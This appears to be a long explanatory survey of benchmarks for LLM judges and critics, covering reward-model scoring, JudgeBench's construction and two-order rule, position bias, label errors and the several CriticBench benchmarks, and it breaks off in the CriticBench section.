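# Benchmarks for LLM judges and critics: correct verdicts and useful critiques

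## What judges and critics produce, and four ways to score it

Developers of large language models (LLMs) often use one model to assess another's answers. A judge is an LLM asked to decide whether an answer is correct, how good it is, or which of two answers is better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether judges can pick the correct answer to hard questions, describes their main uses. Judges rank models, supply rewards during training, and choose the best of several candidate answers once a model is in use. Human assessors can do the same work, but collecting their judgements at scale is slow and expensive.

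A judge's decision is called its verdict. Many judges also write a critique, which describes the answer's faults and merits and may include advice on fixing the faults. A model that writes critiques is called a critic, and one model often gives both a verdict and a critique in a single reply. *DeepCritic* (2025), which studies critiques of mathematical solutions, uses separate symbols for the two. For each step of a solution, the critic writes a critique *c* and then a judgement *j*, which is 1 for correct and −1 for incorrect. The judgement appears to follow from the critique, and several benchmarks published since 2023 provide evidence on how reliably a correct *j* indicates a good *c*.

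### Scores and written judgements

The conventional reward model writes nothing. A scalar reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. The usual link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ on question x:

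P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model gives the first a 0.82 probability of winning. Equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled winner, summed over all pairs. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

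*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits of this method. It cannot represent ties, it assumes that preferences are transitive, and in practice longer answers tend to score higher. It also combines every quality into one number, so the score can't show that an answer is safe but unhelpful.

A generative reward model is a judge that writes out its reasons, usually before the verdict, and whose verdict then serves as a training reward. If training needs a number, developers can use the log-probability that the model assigns to the verdict token (the "A" in "A is better"), a common method described in *Reward Auditor* (2025). Judges and generative reward models differ mostly in how they are used. *Think Twice* (2025), for example, counts general chat models such as GPT-4o among the generative reward models it compares. Some judges that could explain their verdicts are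 not asked to. Tan and colleagues, for example, prompted the simplest judge they tested to name only the preferred answer.

Developers want the text because a person can check it, unlike a score of 0.5, and because the generator, the model that wrote the answer, can use it to guide a second attempt. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) observed in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that comparing two answers typically takes a human several minutes and yields a single bit of information. A written comment can carry much more. The text may also improve accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, credit generative reward models with more accurate and robust judgements than scalar ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, see the greatest benefit in areas such as creative writing, where no program can check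 the answer.

### One wrong solution, three critiques

Suppose a teacher has 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 5. How many are left? A generator writes 3 × 12 = 34, then 34 − 5 = 29. The right answer is 31, because 3 × 12 is 36. Three critics review the solution.

| Critique | Verdict | Reason | Verdict matches the label | Answer if the generator follows the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incorrect | 3 × 12 is 36, not 34 | Yes | 31 |
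| B | Incorrect | The 5 should be added, not subtracted | Yes | 39 |
| C | Correct | No fault found | No | 29 |

A verdict-based score ranks A and B equally and C below them. But for a generator that follows the critiques, B is no more useful than C, and perhaps less, because following it ruins a correct step. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to check real critiques for this fault, in which the verdict correctly marks a solution as wrong but the analysis misses the actual error and may lead to another wrong answer. *RealCritic* also describes a similar fault in critiques of correct solutions, where the verdict is "correct" but the analysis claims there is an error in one of the steps.

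### Four ways to score a critic

Verdict accuracy, the share of cases in which the verdict matches a known label, is the easiest score to obtain. It needs only a set of answers whose correctness someone has already established, and a program can compute it. Because it ignores the critique, it cannot distinguish A from B. It also rewards guessing: a generator that guesses at the pen problem will rarely get 31, but a judge that guesses between two verdicts will be right half the time if there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Li and colleagues make the same point about reward models that choose between two answers.

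A person or a capable model can instead grade the text of the critique, either directly or by comparing it with one that a human wrote. A careful grader will prefer A to B, but must find the multiplication error to see that B missed it, so the quality of the grades depends on how well the grader can find errors. The grades also don't show whether a generator could use the advice. "There is a slip in the arithmetic" is true of the pen solution, and it might be enough for one generator, while another would need to be told which line is wrong and what the correct product is.

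Tang and colleagues score a critique by the corrected answer that follows it, which they call closed-loop evaluation. Open-loop evaluation scores the verdict or critique by itself. Under closed-loop evaluation, A succeeds and B fails, but the score doesn't separate the critic's contribution from the generator's. A strong generator may ignore B, redo the sum and reach 31, while a weak one may read A, write 36 and then subtract incorrectly. If the original answer was already correct, the critic only has to avoid making it worse.

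Developers can also train another model, the policy, using the judge's verdicts as rewards, and then test the policy on fresh problems. This method comes closest to what reward models are for. But the critique never reaches the policy, and A and B produce the same reward for the solution that ends in 29. B's reasoning would do harm on other solutions to the same problem, because a judge that applied it consistently would mark 36 − 5 = 31 as wrong and reward 36 + 5 = 41. A training run is expensive, and its result also depends on the policy, the data and the training method, so a poor result does not show which critiques caused it.

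### Recognising a flaw and putting it into words

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem in 2022. They were interested in how people could supervise work that is too long or too difficult for them to check alone. A model could help by pointing out flaws, but it would be a poor assistant if it couldn't explain them, however accurate its verdicts on which answers are good or bad.

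They fine-tuned language models on human examples of several tasks at once: answering a question, deciding whether an answer contains any flaw, writing a critique, deciding whether a critique is valid and helpful, and revising the answer. They worked mainly with summaries of one aspect of a text, drawn from a collection of more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages. In one example, the question is about a story's setting, the answer describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Because a single model learned all the tasks, the researchers expected that any information the answering model had about a mistake would also be available to the critic.

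The common scale for comparing the abilities is the quality of the answers that each one helps to select. Generation (G) is the average quality of one answer. For discrimination (D), the model writes two answers, estimates the probability that each has flaws, and keeps the one with the lower probability. For critiquing (C), the model writes a critique of each answer, a human rates whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the milder criticism is kept. One of the quality measures was a win rate against ordinary answers from the same model. A plain sample scores 0.5. A perfect chooser between two candidates scores 0.75, because a random pick from the same pair is the same answer half the time, which counts as a tie, and the worse answer the other half.

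The CD gap is D minus C. When it is positive, the model's bare verdicts select better answers than its written critiques do, even after a human has weighed the critiques. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap on summaries and on four tasks where a program could supply the truth: adding six-digit numbers, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), alphabetizing words, and answering reading-comprehension questions from the RACE dataset.

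Discrimination and critiquing both did better than plain generation, except when a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT and negative for addition, alphabetical order and RACE. On summaries, it stayed roughly constant from the weakest to the strongest of the five models. It may have shrunk as models grew on most of the synthetic tasks, but the trend was the opposite on RACE. OpenAI's short summary of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concluded from the summarisation results that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

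That conclusion needs some care because C's output gets a check that D's does not. Someone who can recognise a valid critique checks C's output, so the critic can raise a doubtful objection and leave the checker to reject it. In the addition task, a critique names one digit and its correct value, and the program confirms or rejects it. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the negative gaps, and that the gaps would turn positive if the model had to assess its own critiques, but they did not investigate further.

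A positive gap is also ambiguous. The researchers noted that a discriminator might recognise a particular human author's style and guess that the summary is flawed because that author's summaries tend to be, without having found a flaw in it. Some of what looks like unspoken knowledge could then be a statistical guess, with no identified flaw to describe. Any high verdict score could also partly reflect this kind of guessing.

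Giving the human eight critiques per answer instead of one raised C, but C still seemed to fall short of D. In a separate test, the largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. In one method, the model rated several critiques for helpfulness, and the choice was based on the most helpful one. This worked better as the number of critiques rose, but never as well as the model's direct judgement of whether the summary had flaws.

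The critiques still helped human checkers find flaws. Checkers who saw eight model-written critiques alongside a summary with a planted flaw found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. On ordinary model-written summaries, the share in which checkers found something to criticise rose from 54% to 78%. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted checkers valid, nearly the same as the 73% for unassisted ones, so the assisted checkers were not just accepting whatever the model offered.

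The gains for the model's own revisions were less clear. Saunders and colleagues asked models to revise their summaries with a critique and, as a control, without one. Smaller models gained little or nothing from either. Larger models improved both ways, and revision with a critique appeared to do better only when the model wrote several critiques and the researchers used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work even better. So an improved answer after a critique doesn't by itself show that the critique helped, because a second attempt may improve the answer whatever the critique contains.

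The direction of these results is more informative today than their size. The models date from 2022 and were trained on these tasks only with supervised fine-tuning. Summaries have no objective standard of correctness, and the human raters agreed with one another on only about 75% of comparisons.

Later work has looked inside models for signs that they recognize errors without saying so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the written reasoning of models that work through a problem before answering. The models could recover and give the right final answer even though the written reasoning was wrong, and their internal activations in these runs were linearly separable from those in clean runs. The models almost never recovered from their own errors. The recovery rate was 1.9% for one model, R1-8B, on grade-school mathematics problems and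 below 1% in every other case. Part of this difference may be due to selection, since an error that survives to the end of a model's own reasoning is one the model has already failed to catch.

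## JudgeBench: choosing the correct answer on hard questions

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires reliable labels. Most early tests of LLM judges used labels from people who read two answers and chose the better one. Tan and colleagues argue that this works for simple requests but not for hard ones. Crowd workers with a few minutes to compare two proofs or programs may choose the longer or more plausible one, and a judge that makes the same mistake then gets credit for agreeing with them. JudgeBench therefore uses questions that already had answer keys or program tests.

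JudgeBench ranks the criteria for preferring an answer, putting instruction following first, factual and logical correctness second, and style last. If the question is the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is preferable to "1+1=2" because it addresses the question, even though it is wrong and "1+1=2" is true. Each JudgeBench pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, and the judge has to choose the correct one.

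### From exam questions to answer pairs

The questions come from three existing collections. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplies logic puzzles for the reasoning category and competition problems for mathematics. The coding problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

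GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, wrote several answers to each question, and a program marked each answer as right or wrong. Tan and colleagues kept only the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For MMLU-Pro, they began with 100 questions from each discipline, 1,400 in all, and report 7,000 answers, which would be five per question. They kept only 347 of these questions, from which they drew 11 pairs of answers per discipline.

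This filter is based on the conjecture that if a model can't answer a question reliably, it will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The filter also removes the easiest questions, since GPT-4o gets those right every time.

Some answers failed the automatic check for trivial reasons. On MMLU-Pro, the model had to repeat its chosen letter five times so that a program could find it. In one case GPT-4o correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked the answer wrong. If this answer were used as the wrong one in a pair, both answers would be correct, and a judge might pick the "correct" one because of its tidier format. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each LiveBench and MMLU-Pro answer, together with the official solution, to a second checker, GPT-4o-mini, and discarded answers on which the two checkers disagreed. On MMLU-Pro, the checkers agreed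 on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers.

The finished set has 350 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. This is a small set, particularly for coding, where each pair accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the score. To see whether size mattered, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge category to 770 pairs and tested six judges again. Scores changed by up to about four points, but the judges' ranking stayed the same.

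### Why one model writes both answers

In JudgeBench, the same model writes both the correct and the incorrect answer in each pair. Pairing answers from different models would be simpler, but a weak model's mistakes can be easy to spot, a judge could go by a model's recognisable style instead of the content, and judges tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. Using one model mostly removes these cues. The correct answers average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge that prefers longer answers gains almost nothing.

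The drawback is a bias against GPT-4o, the model that generated the pairs, because the pairs come from questions that are hard for that model in particular. To measure the bias, Tan and colleagues used the same process to generate 270 pairs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own.

Claude's 19.5-point drop seems to come partly from its pairs being harder in general, not only from judging its own work. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, even though judging its own pairs should put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a judge loses *p* points on its own pairs, and any judge loses *h* points on Claude's. Then *p* + *h* = 19.5 for Claude and *h* − *p* = 2.7 for GPT-4o, so *h* = 11.1 and *p* = 8.4. By this estimate, the bias accounts for less than half of Claude's drop, though two models are too few to establish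 such a rule.

### Two orders, and what a guess is worth

Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a fault called position bias. For example, Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose the answer labelled A in 624 of 700 cases when given each of JudgeBench's 350 pairs in both orders with a plain prompt.

Tan and colleagues therefore show each pair to the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. The judge gets credit if both verdicts favour the correct answer, or if one does and the other is a tie. Two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as an error. The table shows how this rule changes the score a judge can expect from guessing. The middle column assumes that the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs.

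| How the judge behaves | Accuracy in one order | Score under the two-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses, but picks the same answer in both orders | 50% | 50% |
| Is right 75% of the time in each order, independently | 75% | 56% |

The last figure, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, assumes that the two verdicts are independent. They rarely are, because a pair that is hard in one order is usually hard in the other. If the judge never declares a tie and has the same accuracy *p* in each order, its score lies between 2*p* − 1 and *p*. With *p* at 75%, it scores 75% if it fails on the same pairs both times, and 50% if it never fails on the same pair twice.

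Mistral-7B scored 7.43%, close to the score of a judge that always picks the first answer. JudgeLM-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, scored 25.14%, almost exactly the score expected from coin flips. It gave contradictory verdicts on 59.71% of the pairs, more than the 50% expected from coin flips, and chose the first answer far more often than the second.

Tan and colleagues use 50% as the baseline for random guessing, and conclude that GPT-4o with a plain prompt does no better than chance and that most fine-tuned judges do much worse. But 50% is the right baseline only for a judge that guesses the same response in both orders. A score of 50.86% could come from a perfectly consistent judge with no ability, or from one that is right about 71% of the time in each order and whose errors in the two orders are independent.

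The baseline matters most in comparisons with scalar reward models, which score each answer separately and so can't contradict themselves when the answers are swapped. Tan and colleagues tested five, which scored between 59.43% and 64.29%, and concluded that they generally outperform LLM judges. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because a judge gets no credit for a pair if its two verdicts contradict each other. The company Skywork trained both a judge and a reward model on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge scored 53.43% and the reward model 62.29%. The judge contradicted itself on 18.86% of the pairs, and one of its two verdicts was right each time. Its average accuracy in a single order was therefore 53.43 + 18.86/2 = 62.86%, slightly above the reward model's.

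The two-order rule still measures something useful, since a developer can't act on a verdict that changes with the order of the answers. But a judge can easily be consistent without being accurate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares numerical representations of the texts without generating any text. Swapping the answers changed its choice in only 0.02% of cases across several benchmarks, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.5%, indistinguishable from chance.

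### The original results

The scores Tan and colleagues published are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and are now mainly of historical interest. With the plain prompt, which forbids any explanation, GPT-4o scored 50.86%. A longer prompt, taken from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, instructs the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and then choose one of five verdicts, including a tie. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.57%. On 350 pairs, sampling error is about five points either way, so the gain from the longer prompt is uncertain.

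Much larger gains came from models that reason at length before they answer. With the Arena-Hard prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.43% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.14%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.57%, 76.57% and 80.86% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the other models, at 64.29%. The gains were uneven across categories. At its high setting, o3-mini got every coding pair right but only 67.53% of the knowledge pairs.

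Judges fine-tuned for the task did worse than one might expect, scoring from 13.14% for PandaLM to 57.43% for Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge. Some failures had little to do with judging ability. PandaLM and JudgeLM accept only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many answers. PandaLM also gave a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and one version of the judge Prometheus 2 often gave verdicts that the scoring program could not read. ChatEval, in which two copies of GPT-4o discuss the answers before scoring them, reached only 34%, well below a single GPT-4o with the plain prompt.

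Fine-tuning helped when judges were compared with their base models. Under the two-order rule, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge beat the Llama model it was built on by 12.57 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat its base model by 5.14.

### Solving and judging

To test whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, Tan and colleagues asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions and compared their accuracy with their scores as judges.

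| Model | Mathematics: solver | Mathematics: judge | Coding: solver | Coding: judge | Overall: solver | Overall: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.93% | 75.00% | 73.81% | 59.52% | 54.57% | 56.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.71% | 66.07% | 88.10% | 64.29% | 64.57% | 64.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.27% | 69.64% | 66.67% | 50.00% | 57.71% | 56.86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.50% | 64.29% | 64.29% | 26.19% | 40.29% | 47.14% |

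Three of the four models verify answers about as well as they solve the problems. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated.

However, the design makes some of this agreement likely. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge solve the problem before looking for errors, so its verdict is often a comparison with its own solution. GPT-4o's solving rate also partly depends on the filter, which kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Chance scores differ too, since a solver guessing randomly among ten options scores 10%, while a judge flipping coins scores 25% under the two-order rule.

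All four judges did better than the corresponding solvers in mathematics, by 5 to 27 points, but worse in coding, by 14 to 38 points. Tan and colleagues infer that logical errors in mathematics are easier to identify and that code is harder to evaluate.

A judge can also do well in mathematics without identifying any error. It can solve the problem itself, pick the candidate whose final answer matches its own, and guess when neither matches. GPT-4o solved 58.93% of the mathematics questions. If it always chose correctly on those, it would need to be right on only 39% of the others to reach its 75% score as a judge. Guessing could achieve that, since it scores between 25% and 50% depending on how consistent the guesses are. This shortcut rarely works for code, because two programs can both differ from the judge's own and still look reasonable. The judge then has to work out which one fails,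 and the failure may appear only on an unusual input.

If judging ability depends on solving ability, a judge will be least reliable on answers to problems it can't solve. Developers who want to check a stronger model's work with a weaker one face this difficulty. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which tested JEV, a much cheaper commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each label but no text. On chat quality, safety and whether a given source supports an answer, JEV came within about two points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, it trailed by 7 to 28 points. The researchers describe this as the difference between verdicts a judge can read off the text and verdicts it has to derive.

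JEV's probabilities can partly make up for its lower accuracy. Its errors were concentrated among its less confident verdicts, so Li and colleagues accepted the confident ones and passed the remaining pairs to GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, where JEV alone was 12 points behind Astra, this closed 94% of the gap but required passing on 65% of the pairs. JEV's confidence often indicated which pairs were too hard for it, but there were so many of these that the saving was small.

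Training can weaken the link between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to judge answers. Tan and colleagues took the results for small reward models as evidence that developers can train a specialised verifier from a weak model to judge a stronger one. Their comparison mixed the two scoring rules, but Skywork's small judge scored 12.57 points higher than its base model under the same rule, which supports the same conclusion. It is less clear how far the method extends, since even after this gain the judge chose the correct answer in both orders on only about half of the pairs.

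### Where scores stand in 2026

The best recent scores are much higher than 80.86%, but few are directly comparable with it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) lists Kimi-K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 93.5%. It studies why judges disagree about subjective qualities, and JudgeBench was one of 17 sources of its pairs.

The 93.5% is 144 correct verdicts out of 154. Cao and colleagues collected 617 JudgeBench pairs, nearly all of the 620 that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together produced. They trained on 463 and tested on the other 154. The test set therefore appears to mix the two generators and all four categories, and it is a coincidence that JudgeBench's knowledge category also has 154 pairs. Each judge saw each pair in only one order when it gave its overall verdict.

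If Kimi-K3 were equally accurate in the other order and gave no ties, its score under the original rule would be between 87.0% and 93.5%. Sampling error on 154 pairs adds about four points of uncertainty either way. So Kimi-K3 is probably a better judge than o3-mini on its high setting, though the figure doesn't prove it.

High scores are no longer limited to very large models. Seven of the 21 judges in the same test scored above 85%, including Qwen3.6-27B at 90.9% and Gemma-4-26B at 89.6%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.2%, higher than the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 71.4%. Position bias persists, however. When Cao and colleagues asked the two smallest Qwen models which answer had more of a particular quality, both chose the answer shown second about 80% of the time.

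*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) used all 620 pairs. When asked for scores from 1 to 10, Qwen3.5-35B agreed with the labels on 87.38% of pairs and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 75.81%. gpt-oss-120b scored 79.4% on the standard 350 pairs, which come from GPT-4o, and 71.1% on Claude's pairs, so pooling the two sets lowers its result by about 3.6 points.

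Another, more structured method has the judge compare the importance of several criteria, two at a time, and uses a formula to turn the comparisons into weights. The final score combines the weighted assessment with the direct score. The method's best version raised gpt-oss-120b from 75.81% to 82.10% and the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 69.83% to 77.60%, but made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-35B. An explicit set of criteria seems to help weaker judges most, though the test measures only whether it improves their verdicts.

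Li and colleagues give the most direct information about a leading proprietary model, GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the best score among the 17 judges they compared on the 350 GPT-4o pairs. People also reviewed the 69 JudgeBench items with disputed labels, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 57 items and with JEV on one.

Recent papers also differ in how they score unreadable verdicts. *RTLC* (2026), which describes a prompting method that ends in a critique stage, counts them as wrong, while *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact judge, leaves them out of the calculation. If a judge gives 72 correct verdicts on 100 pairs and 10 verdicts are unreadable, its accuracy is 72% under *RTLC*'s rule and 80% under *JudgePanel*'s.

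| Work | Pairs | When a pair counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 350 by GPT-4o, with the 270 by Claude reported separately | Both orders favour the correct answer, or one does and the other is a tie |
| Cao and colleagues | 154 held back from 617 | One verdict in one order |
| He and colleagues | 620 | The judge's scores favour the correct answer |
| Li and colleagues | 350 by GPT-4o | One verdict in a random order, with the reverse order as a separate check |
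| *RTLC* | 350 by GPT-4o | The verdict matches the label, and unreadable verdicts are wrong |
| *JudgePanel* | 620 | The verdict matches the label, without the unreadable ones; a separate "stable accuracy" requires both orders |

### Training judges to reason

Reasoning models did well on JudgeBench without being trained as judges. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train judges to reason. In this method, a model produces many outputs and learns from a reward for each. *JURIST* (2026) describes small judges for code that write out their reasoning, for instance about edge cases and running time, before they choose a solution. The reward depends on whether the final choice is correct, so nobody has to label the reasoning, which makes the training data much cheaper.

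*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a more detailed reward. Its judge scores each answer's helpfulness and then ranks the two answers. The judge earns 4 points for a correct ranking, loses half a point if its scores contradict the ranking, and loses 8 points if its verdict is unreadable. It also loses points for scores far from their targets. The developers used 262,834 examples and showed each pair in both orders, so a preference for one position would earn nothing on average. They also report a JudgeBench score, but on a smaller subset and with a limit on output length.

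In both cases, the reasoning affects the reward only through the judge's decisions. A judge that makes the right choice for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that finds the error. This kind of training should raise JudgeBench scores, since the benchmark measures nearly the same thing as the reward, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve critiques.

### Wrong labels and familiar questions

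An objective label can still be wrong if the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, with the answers of 114 models. They used a model from educational testing, in which the probability that a test-taker's answer matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ( a(θ − b) )

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is again the logistic function. The floor *c* allows for guessing. The ceiling *d* is the probability that an arbitrarily strong test-taker would match the answer key.

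When a question's answer key is correct, stronger models match it more often and *d* is close to 1. When the key is wrong, stronger models tend to agree on a different answer, so their match rate falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, with the ceiling at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the 874 of 19,164 questions where 0 fitted better. By their reference labels, 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 produced those labels by combining the opinions of several strong models, so an error that strong models share could distort both the flagging and the labels used to check it.

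Some of the errors had carried over from one benchmark to another, and Land and Bikel give faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro as an example. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro. The second check during construction would not have caught a wrong key, because GPT-4o-mini judged only whether the response matched the official answer.

Wrong answer keys may therefore explain part of o3-mini's 67.53% in knowledge, but probably not most of it. Kimi-K3 disagreed with only ten of the 154 labels in its test set, so label errors can't be very common there unless it had learned the wrong keys. More likely, o3-mini is weak in knowledge because reasoning helps with puzzles and code but can't supply a missing fact. The scores of gpt-oss-120b are consistent with this. They work out at about 67% for GPT-4o's knowledge pairs, against 87% to 93% in the other three categories.

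A model could learn the keys if its training data included the questions or the pairs. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench reduce this risk by adding new problems, but JudgeBench's copies of their problems have been public and unchanged since 2024. Tan and colleagues suspected that RewardBench, an older test of reward models, had this problem already. The best scores on its mathematics and code sections had reached 97%, and developers often trained reward models on one of the datasets RewardBench uses.

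Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a highly ranked reward model, agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its training data, 40 million public preference pairs, may have included some of the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. The responses alone aren't enough to tell which. The finding combines results from preference benchmarks, so it doesn't establish contamination of JudgeBench in particular. But ability is a less likely explanation when a judge agrees with wrong labels than when it agrees with correct ones, so known label errors could be a useful test for these problems.

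### Harder tests with objective labels

JudgeBench still separates weak judges from strong ones, but it has little room left to separate the best, and other tests have more room. Cao and colleagues gave the same 21 judges several of these other tests, again presenting the answers in only one order. On JudgeBench, the judges averaged 73.2% and Kimi-K3 scored 93.5%. On pairs from PPE, a benchmark whose "best-of-K" section includes correctness labels, the average was 66.6% and Kimi-K3 scored 80.9%. On IF-RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether judges can tell how well an answer follows its instructions, the average was 54.7% and Kimi-K3 scored 73.8%.

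RM-Bench includes each answer in several styles, so a plain correct answer can be paired with an elaborate, well-formatted wrong one to distract the judge. On this hardest combination, the 21 judges averaged 65.1%. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels, though. Land and Bikel found that many of the doubtful RM-Bench items paired a forcibly shortened correct answer with a detailed wrong one. The shortening could harm an answer more than the inserted error did, so a judge that chose the detailed answer was not always choosing on style alone.

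Another way to get a label is to damage a good answer and label the original as better. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this in several languages by making controlled changes to reference answers, and it shows each pair in both orders to measure position bias. The method needs no answer key, but the label is valid only if the change makes the answer worse. Planted errors may also differ from the errors models make on their own.

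*RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of whole conversations, also with labels fixed in advance. A manual check of 120 pairs found that the labels were mostly sound, but the wrong and ambiguous ones were concentrated among the hardest pairs. *RankJudge* excludes the hardest 5% when scoring judges. As judges improve, label errors will account for a growing share of the pairs they still fail on, so anyone building a harder test will first have to check the labels on those pairs.

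JudgeBench's method can produce new pairs from any set of questions that has an answer key and a way to check answers. A stronger generator should produce harder pairs, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In 2026, Li and colleagues still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 270 pairs as one of two new tests for JEV, which trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points across the two.

### What the label leaves unchecked

A JudgeBench label depends only on the final result: the letter chosen, the solution to a puzzle, or whether a program passes its tests. The answer labeled correct may contain faulty reasoning; on a multiple-choice question, for example, a model can reach the right letter by elimination or luck. The answer labeled incorrect may be sound until a slip in its last line. A judge that prefers the better argument in such a pair is marked wrong.

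JudgeBench measures verdict accuracy, so a judge's reasons don't affect its score. JudgeLM gives its scores before explaining them, and Tan and colleagues stopped it after 16 tokens, which left little room for an explanation. Li and colleagues told their judges to return a verdict and probabilities with no rationale, and GPT-6 Astra still tied for the best score. It may have reasoned privately before it answered, but a high score doesn't require a critique that anyone can read. The Arena-Hard prompt requires judges to identify and correct mistakes, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they found the real ones.

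One result from Cao and colleagues suggests that a judge's overall verdicts can be better than its more specific assessments. They asked each judge to compare the answers on 87 qualities, including factual accuracy, logical validity and the correctness of each step, then fitted a formula to predict the label from these comparisons alone. The formula was more accurate than the judge's own overall verdict on most of their 17 sources. On JudgeBench it was less accurate on average, and using it instead of the verdict lowered Kimi-K3's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.5%. Part of the drop may come from fitting 87 weights to only 463 examples, and the formula used only comparisons that stayed the same in both answer orders. The drop could also occur because the judge can tell which answer is correct but can't reliably say where the other went wrong. JudgeBench can't show which explanation is right, because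 its data don't record where the error is in each wrong answer.

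## CriticBench: critiquing and correcting scored side by side

JudgeBench scores a judge's choice between two answers and does not use the judge's reasons. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions, criticise an existing answer to each one, and revise that answer using the critique. Comparing the three scores gives some evidence on whether a model that recognises a wrong answer can also correct it.

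### Three benchmarks with one name

Three groups each published a benchmark called CriticBench between October 2023 and February 2024. One of them, which grades the text of critiques, is now called *CriticEval* (2024), but some papers still cite it by its original title, *CriticBench: Evaluating Large Language Models as Critic*.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the name CriticBench before either of the other groups, in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. They collected 780,000 answers from Google's PaLM-2 models to questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), HumanEval (short programs) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They kept about 3,000. For the wrong answers, they chose ones likely to fool a critic, such as the most frequent wrong result or a program that passed most of its tests.

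The critic writes an analysis of the answer and then a verdict, but only the verdict is scored. Luo and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that good intermediate reasoning and correct final answers tend to go together. That evidence comes from studies of step-by-step problem solving, so they assume the same holds for criticising.

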